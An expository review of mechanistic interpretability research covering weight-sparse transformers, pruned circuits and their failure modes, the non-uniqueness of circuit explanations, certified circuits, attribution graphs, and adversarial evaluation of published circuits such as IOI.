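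After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string.

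To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$. The node runs normally if $\tau_i$ is positive. Otherwise the researchers fix it at its average value over the training data. A search by gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes still running, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra node. This process is called pruning. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The first term depends on the right answers to the task, not on the full model's answers.

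The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe completely. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`.

1. At the opening `("`, one neuron in an early MLP block becomes active. It would also be active at `('`, so it detects an opening quotation mark of either type.
2. A second neuron in the same block is positive at `("` and negative at `('`, so it records the type.
3. At the end of the text, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
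4. The copied signal is positive, which raises the score of `")` over `')`.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine edges, so a person could look through all of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand these components without starting from a particular task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is about explaining single weights.

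Researchers also made correct predictions from a circuit that closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head leads the model to use two closing brackets if the average is high enough. For a given number of open brackets, the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to use too few closing brackets on long nested lists. They also expected it to use too many on a flat list that follows a comment containing unmatched open brackets.

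Both attacks worked. The long lists caused errors in the full, unpruned model and in ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the circuit shows what the model computes than its small size is, because the researchers used the circuit to find a weakness that there was no reason to expect pruning to produce.

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Under mean ablation, the sparse model's circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

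Sparse models have more readable circuits, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of frontier models. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but a less capable model. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but the researchers haven't been able to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

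They have also begun using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are early results on two tasks in small models.

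Gao and colleagues treat size as only a proxy for understanding. They chose three simple-looking circuits to study in detail, and each took a researcher about a day. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 other components with 1,217 edges. They also removed some redundant parts by hand and strengthened two signals to compensate.

A node count doesn't show how much a reader must learn about each node either. If a neuron is either on or off, the reader only needs to know when it is on. If its strength matters, the reader must also know what the different strengths mean. For example, one signal in the bracket circuit has separate levels for outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Gao and colleagues tested whether strength matters by allowing every node only two values. Many circuits still worked but others did not, and the results were noisy.

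### A circuit for a task that makes no sense

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained similar models on simple stories and repeated the main comparison. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks. On a third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. The researcher then compared the circuits with what the full models do.

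One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The researcher changed the required answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, although neither word makes sense there. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still small, and a researcher who saw only the circuit's size and accuracy would have judged it a success. Earlier work had found something similar in vision, where choosing which parts of a network to keep could give good performance even when its weights were random.

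The number of possible circuits helps explain this. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about $10^{87}$ ways to keep 30 of them. The pronoun task has only ten names and two answers, so it is not very hard to satisfy. With so many possible circuits, some may produce the right outputs by accident.

Comparing the circuit's answers with the full model's would presumably expose the nonsense circuit. This comparison wouldn't be enough for a task the model does well, because any circuit that gets the right answers will agree with the model, whatever mechanism it uses. The researcher found such differences in mechanism by examining internal computations.

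In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns has no nodes that control this head's attention, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still works because the signals it copies are strong at names and very weak elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, although finding it is an important part of how the full model works.

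Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning:

| Task | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified IOI | The node is negative at female names | The node is positive at male names |
| Simplified IOI | The node signals the gender of the first person | At the end of the sentence, its value doesn't depend on the first person |
| Question mark or full stop | The node separates questions from statements | The node doesn't separate them |

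The simplified IOI task uses sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him". The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The two rules give opposite answers when both people have the same gender.

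On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 (counting only "him" and "her"), so it can't have relied mainly on avoiding the second person's gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender sentences. These circuits were small and accurate on the sentences used to find them, but they followed a rule that the full model doesn't use.

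### How pruning can change the computation

A pruned circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, partly because of layer normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales its vectors to a standard size. Suppose that many nodes in the full model together add 10 units in the direction of the right answer, in a vector of length 50. When the model rescales the vector to length 1, those 10 units become 0.2. A pruned circuit might add only 1 unit, but in a vector that has shrunk to length 2, so rescaling gives 0.5.

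A researcher can prevent this by dividing the circuit's vector by the number the full model would use. In the example, the circuit's contribution would be 1/50, or 0.02. When the replication froze the scale this way, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This suggests that rescaling had made some of the earlier circuits look more capable than they were.

Freezing the scale didn't solve the whole problem. The new circuits did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The researcher tuned the search settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice might explain some of the difference.

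The effects of ablations can also cancel each other out. In Niels and Iván's example, removing both constant nodes changed nothing, but removing only one ruined the answer. In a large network, a search can combine many such removals until their effects add up to almost any output. The remaining nodes then appear to produce an answer that actually depends on which other nodes were removed.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, has seen the same problem there and suggests removing a different random selection of the nodes outside the circuit on each of many runs. If two nodes are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter whether one or both are missing. A stricter version of the test searches for the removals that do the most damage, much like the worst-case replacements in a compact proof.

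The opponent needs limits, because it could otherwise break a correct circuit by finding a harmful combination of random noise for each prompt. Researchers could, for example, make it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts. Scores would depend on how much freedom the opponent has, so researchers would need to agree on its limits before comparing them. The replication didn't include a test of this kind.

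The replication also replaced missing signals with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher chose zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits for the same loss, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The failures show that searching for the best combination of size and task performance can favour misleading circuits, and can even lead a researcher to choose a less suitable ablation. Because the ablations differed, the failures don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong.

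The replication casts doubt on the pruning method but doesn't settle whether sparse training makes a model's real mechanisms simpler. To find out, researchers would have to compare sparse and dense models again, using a search that finds more faithful circuits. If the circuits in sparse models were still much smaller, the case for sparse training would be stronger.

Some checks are easy enough to run on any pruned circuit. A researcher can compare each node's activity in the circuit with its activity in the full model, or run the same search on a nonsense task to see how small a meaningless circuit can be. Causal scrubbing would be stricter, though the replication's author worries it may be too strict.

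### Small circuits in ordinary models

It may be possible to find small circuits without training a special model. Arora and colleagues found subject–verb agreement circuits of about 200 neurons in an ordinary model. Earlier researchers had often assumed that single neurons were poor units for circuits and used sparse autoencoders to find better ones. With the method Arora and colleagues chose, neuron circuits were about as small as autoencoder circuits and didn't require training an autoencoder.

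The method, RelP, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. It uses gradients but treats some parts of the calculation as fixed, including the attention patterns and the scale in layer normalisation. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients that the researchers tested. With attention patterns fixed, the estimate leaves out any contribution a neuron makes by changing where heads attend, which may matter for an explanation of the whole mechanism.

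The connections between neurons are much less compact. In a separate test, the researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed edges, but still needed about 100,000 edges for a faithfulness of just over 80%. The count of about 200 neurons therefore covers only the important parts, and a reader would have to examine far more to follow how they work together.

They also studied the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of a set of 50 such questions,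 changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

Neuron circuits have passed some of the checks that a pruned circuit should face, including testing the circuit on held-out sentences and removing it from the model. Arora and colleagues also chose neurons by their estimated contribution in the full model, rather than searching for the combination with the lowest loss. Their method should therefore be less likely to produce accidental solutions like those found by pruning.

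But their main experiments don't include a nonsense task, a test on sentences where two rules disagree, or random and adversarial removals. They hold the normalisation scale fixed when estimating contributions but not when testing the circuit, so the model can still rescale its vectors during the test. Replacing neurons with their averages probably limits this effect, because the vectors keep the average contribution of everything removed, but nobody appears to have measured how much remains. The researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspects that cancelling ablations may affect recent neuron work too, but hasn't checked.

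Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and ADAG tries to solve this problem by grouping them. In the Dallas example, the readable version contains 23 of the 257 neurons. The steering experiments show that most of its groups influence the answer, but not that the 23 neurons can produce it with the other 234 ablated.

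## Is there one circuit for each behaviour?

Many of the pruned circuits for the simplified IOI task reached the target loss by a rule that the full model doesn't use, so we can't tell from the loss which circuit, if any, is the model's mechanism. The same doubt applies to published circuits, because a researcher who reports "the IOI circuit" has usually found one circuit that passes the test without checking how many others would.

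A circuit explanation can still be true when a different circuit passes the same test. The model may compute the answer by several routes at once, in which case each circuit is true but incomplete. The search may keep a different selection of barely relevant edges each time, which makes the circuits cluttered but not badly wrong. Or the test may be lenient enough to pass circuits unrelated to the model's own computation. A researcher who has only one circuit can't tell these cases apart.

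### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are also identifiable, or whether several can meet the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough for them to test every possible circuit in it.

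They compared two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with IOI. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for the neurons that represent its variables, as in causal abstraction.

For where-then-what, they ran each sub-network with the rest of the network deleted and kept the 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for logic gates that could describe each neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.7. Later neurons can be ambiguous in the same way, so the possible readings multiply. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or roughly 45,500 in all.

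The what-then-where test covered only two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one.

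Some of this abundance comes from the test. The researchers kept every sub-network that got the answers right, including any that would still do so with another edge removed, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with unnecessary connections. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so getting them all right rules out few circuits. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because a perfect score requires the network's internal signals to respond to swaps as the algorithm predicts.

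Each toy network also learned only one task. When the researchers trained a network on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, up to about four gates. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, so it may have fewer rival explanations than its size suggests.

Nobody can list every circuit in a larger network, but Méloux and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum number. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and examined only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers can continue through any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The result shows that realistic data don't remove the problem, but those last layers are only three neurons wide, so it doesn't show that the problem persists in a large model.

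### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in ordinary language models. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, and should then predict the target. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the model's training text without changing the task. On each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, with new prompts each time. This gave 75 circuits.

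The circuits looked different across bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. This gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In every model above 70M, circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

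To check, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges unique to one band. If those extra edges did something special for rare words, they should help much more with rare words than with common ones. The researchers measured this as

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}$$

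In Pythia-1.4b, the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the 70M model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

The edges that appear in all five conditions aren't enough by themselves. They recover 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But the edges that appear in at least three of the five recover at least 99% in every model above 70M. (This is a share of the circuit's accuracy, which is itself lower than the full model's.)

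Much of the variation came from the search. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on prompts from another run as on their own. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, they again found different circuits that transferred well, but circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

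They also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into a prompt from a different band. Models with more than 70M parameters then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a single mechanism than it appears, because the swap worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, for example), where the copied vector may already contain the answer. A successful swap there shows that the model stores answers in a common form, which two different mechanisms could both produce.

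### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

These differences are easy to miss because many studies test circuits less strictly. Suppose a head has 40 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. An edge-level evaluation ablates the other 39. A source-level evaluation preserves all 40 because the head is part of the circuit, so information can reach the output through edges that the search rejected.

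The effect was large for the edges that appear in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, their accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 85 percentage points higher at source level. In the 70M model, the difference was 22 points. A researcher using source-level evaluation would have thought that these few edges were nearly the whole mechanism.

Source-level evaluation is a poor way to compare circuits, because it adds back most of what distinguishes them.

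### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

A finding of no functional difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one. The researchers therefore built a task with two rules, in which the first token of the prompt is a cue that tells the model which rule to follow. Under the first rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different right answers.

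The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not memory, while removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same search and comparisons on these six.

| | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in common | 79% | 21% |
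| Accuracy when transferred | 99.9% of the original | 58% (guessing gives about 50%) |

Adding the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other, and the transfer efficiency was about −0.06. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use separate parts of the network. The researchers had kept only models with that separation, so the control doesn't show that the method can detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads. They acknowledge that it may not detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in pretrained models.

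The search also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together. If the model uses an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, the circuit keeps it at both, and transfer looks better than it should. The paper makes no claim about differences at particular positions or among features inside a component. It covers one family of models and varies only word frequency.

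The edges did help their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, which the paper takes as a sign that resampling produced it. But the circuits of the three largest models barely worked under zero ablation, so their accuracy was too low for much of a difference to appear.

### How redundancy produces many answers

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why searches miss parts of a redundant circuit by treating the way several nodes feed a later one as a logic gate. With an AND gate, the later node needs all its inputs. With an OR gate, any one input is enough, as in the earlier example of two identical circuits. With an ADDER gate, each input contributes part of the effect.

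Noising a clean run and denoising an altered one find different gates:

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect disappears, so the search finds the edge | The other inputs are still missing, so nothing returns |
| OR | Another input is enough, so nothing changes | The effect returns, so the search finds the edge |
| ADDER | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

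Most search methods use noising. A method like ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, can delete the first input of an OR gate without changing the output. The second input then becomes essential, so the method keeps it. If it tried the inputs in the opposite order, it would keep the other one. A model with ten separate two-input OR gates would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally small circuits, all faithful. Methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's effect on the intact model may miss both inputs, because changing either one alone has no effect.

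Even with a perfect search, the smallest circuit also depends on whether the circuit must reproduce the behaviour or removing it must destroy the behaviour. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

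Chen and colleagues propose searching for edges with both noising and denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER edges will end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the model needed together.

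Real attention heads don't fit these categories perfectly. The IOI backup name movers contribute somewhat even when the main name movers are intact, like inputs to an ADDER, and compensate when the main ones are disrupted, like inputs to an OR gate. The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, but in a deep network one gate can hide the effect of another.

### Scoring heads together

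Vaidyanathan and colleagues' JuntaLearner handles such interactions without sorting heads into gates. Philosophers of causation use a similar case: Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so comparing the outcome with and without her throw suggests it made no difference. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, so that without Suzy's throw the bottle would survive.

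Vaidyanathan and colleagues did the same in their test of the IOI name movers when they held later heads at their normal values. If $M$ is the set of heads under test and $W$ the set held fixed, the effect of $M$ is

$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Here $Y$ is the lead of the right answer, $a$ is the clean prompt and $a'$ is the altered one. Only the signals from $M$ differ between the two terms. Nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed, so the method averages over random choices. It also tests heads in groups, because replacing a head and its backup together shows their joint effect.

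Testing groups helped more consistently than holding components fixed. Starting with large groups and shrinking them gave better circuits in all three models than testing single heads throughout. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, even though GPT-2's backup heads for IOI are the standard reason for doing so. On Qwen3, it made circuits more specific to their task but less faithful. The method can rank a group of interacting heads more sensibly, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree that recovering a behaviour and disabling it may lead to different circuits. Their main experiments cover only attention heads.

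### Keeping what recurs

The simplest response to unstable circuits is to repeat the search and keep the edges that recur. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, keeping edges found in at least two, and at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more. This removes edges that one run picked up by chance, but it has no formal guarantee and can take a lot of compute. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

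Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a guarantee. They delete examples at random, run a search on those that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, it goes into the certified circuit. If it is absent from more than that share, the method certifies it as outside. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out. The certified decisions hold for up to $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

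$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the chance of deleting each example. The usual settings for image classifiers, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, give $r = 1$. The reason is that changing one example has no effect on a run that deletes it, which happens 60% of the time. The change can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. With the same $\tau$, a guarantee against five changes would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run.

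By this reasoning, the majority vote stays the same, but a component's share of it can still fall below the 95% threshold. Anani and colleagues state that the certified decision does not change. But by the arithmetic above, the share could fall to 60%, and a new run on the changed examples would then abstain.

On GPT-2, certification made circuits from EAP-IG smaller. The IOI circuit with the best accuracy shrank from 30% of the model's edges to 12.9%, and both versions got every held-out prompt right. The smaller one still has about 4,200 edges, far too many for a person to read. On harder, unfamiliar IOI prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, the uncertified one 85% and the full model 79%. Anani and colleagues count the higher accuracy as an improvement, but a circuit that gets prompts right when the model gets them wrong isn't reproducing the model's behaviour.

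The results for image classifiers have the same weakness. Certified circuits correctly classified 94% of a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 7% for the full model. But the researchers tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

A search that ignored its examples and always returned the same 100 edges would be perfectly stable. More realistically, a search may consistently miss both inputs of an OR gate, and the certificate will then place both outside the circuit. If the search instead picks each input half the time, neither gets enough votes to enter the certified circuit, although the behaviour needs one of them. Something similar may explain why the edges common to all five conditions recovered so little of the copying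 circuit in Pythia-1.4b. Anani and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen examples and the kinds of change they consider.

Another response is to accept that several circuits are equally good. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but give the same predictions. The comparison works only if the rival circuits give the same predictions wherever it matters. Circuits that contain different inputs of the same OR gate give the same predictions for normal runs but different ones for the effect of removing an input.

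A researcher can sometimes replace the whole class of circuits with one better description. For example, "these two heads, plus either of those two" covers both circuits and correctly predicts the effect of removing any of the four heads. This works when the alternative circuits are parts of one redundant mechanism, as the copying circuits seem to be.

When people interpret the same neurons differently, an experiment may help decide between the interpretations. For the neuron that could be computing either OR or AND, a researcher could set its activation to 0.5 and check whether later neurons respond as they do to 0.1 or to 0.9. If they respond in a third way, the neuron is better described as counting how many inputs are true.

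## On which inputs does a circuit hold, and what should a claim about it state?

Two circuits can give the same output on every test prompt and different outputs on the next one, so a claim about a circuit means little until we know its scope: the inputs, task and test conditions on which researchers have checked the circuit. Some published explanations cover a single prompt, while others cover sentences from a few templates, several forms of a task, or all the text a model was trained to predict.

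### One prompt

Attribution graphs have the narrowest scope, because each one traces how a model produced one next token on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built them for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Most nodes in these graphs aren't parts of the original model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It has millions of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

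$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ maps those activations to a vector.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded easy cases, since they were all ones that the original gets right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that gives a different answer on half of these prompts can't explain the original by itself.

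The researchers therefore repair the replacement model separately for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scale at their values from the original run, and add error terms equal to the difference between the MLP blocks' actual output and the transcoder's. The repaired model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is no evidence for the features, because the error terms would supply the whole MLP output even if the transcoder had learned nothing.

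An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its input. The connection strengths depend on where the model attends on this prompt, so a new prompt needs a new graph.

In one example, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter in the right place, to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed.

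A graph that leaves out attention can miss the interesting part of the explanation. When a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

Error terms limit the claim too. They appear in the graph as nodes without inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. In one example graph it was 0.61, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

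The graph's output matches the model's by construction, so the useful test is to change a feature in the original model and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. For pairs of features, predicted influence and measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader test, predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate many layers later.

A graph that passes these tests still covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. So a "say 'during'" feature in a single graph would not explain how Haiku produces the word in general.

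The transcoder also has global weights, connection strengths that don't depend on a prompt. Most were hard to interpret, partly because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers then narrowed the scope to the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5.

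### The worst sentences from a template

A circuit for a template has a wider scope than a circuit for one prompt, but its score is usually an average over the template, which can hide prompts on which the circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts by testing the published circuits for IOI, docstrings and greater-than. For each task, they made a million pairs by combining each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts. They then ran the circuit on each pair under resample ablation and measured the KL divergence between its output and the full model's.

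They paired the prompts in two ways. In matched pairs, the altered prompt keeps most of the original, such as the place and the object in an IOI sentence. In free pairs, any altered prompt can go with any original.

| Circuit | Matched: average | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Free: average | Free: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
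| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the full model gives a name a probability close to 100%, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that name about 0.015%. The sentences that cause such failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives somebody a necklace. GPT-2 small's top answer for the recipient is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst-matched cases the paper lists, the circuit's top answer was the giver, so it failed at the task itself as well as at matching the probabilities of other words.

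The results for free pairs are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this pairing by arguing that changing the object or the place shouldn't matter, because nothing in the account of the IOI circuit depends on them. But on many of the worst free pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them". This matters less if the circuit is only meant to choose between two names.

Many of the worst free pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the circuit also did especially badly on these two objects when the researchers grouped all the prompts by object. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Gender would fit the ten listed cases at least as well, since in each one the giver has a man's name, the recipient has a woman's name, and the altered sentence contains only men's names. The data used only eight objects, so there may be worse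 cases that nobody has tried.

The greater-than circuit held up much better, and its failures could have been predicted. They occur when the original prompt has a year late in the century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, and the altered prompt has a year ending in 01, which leaves almost all of them valid.

Random sampling can't find the worst sentence a template can produce, but it can put a limit on how often bad ones occur. Take $n$ random prompts, sort their divergences from low to high, and pick the value at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. The chance that this value is at least as high as the true $p$-th percentile (with $p$ written as a fraction) is at least

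$$1 - e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

The margin $\epsilon$ makes the estimate cautious. According to the formula, researchers need almost 60,000 prompts to be 95% sure that the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile, but an exact calculation shows that 1,049 are enough. They could therefore use only about a thousand prompts to report a value that the divergence stays below on 99% of sentences. This limit applies only to sentences drawn in the same way as the sample.

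### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the form of the sentence by duplicating names. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on similar prompts, but Nainani and colleagues also tested the circuit. One version inserts "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence, so both names occur twice. Another adds "Mary sat on a bench" after "Mary was happy", so "Mary" occurs three times. A circuit that discards repeated names should fail on both.

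| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model because of the ablation test. The circuit's definition gives the duplicate token heads information about only one token, the second "John", because no other token mattered on ordinary IOI sentences. The test replaces the paths from all other tokens, including the extra "Mary", with averages, so the circuit receives only one repeated name, the one it should discard. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the extra "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends mainly to "John".

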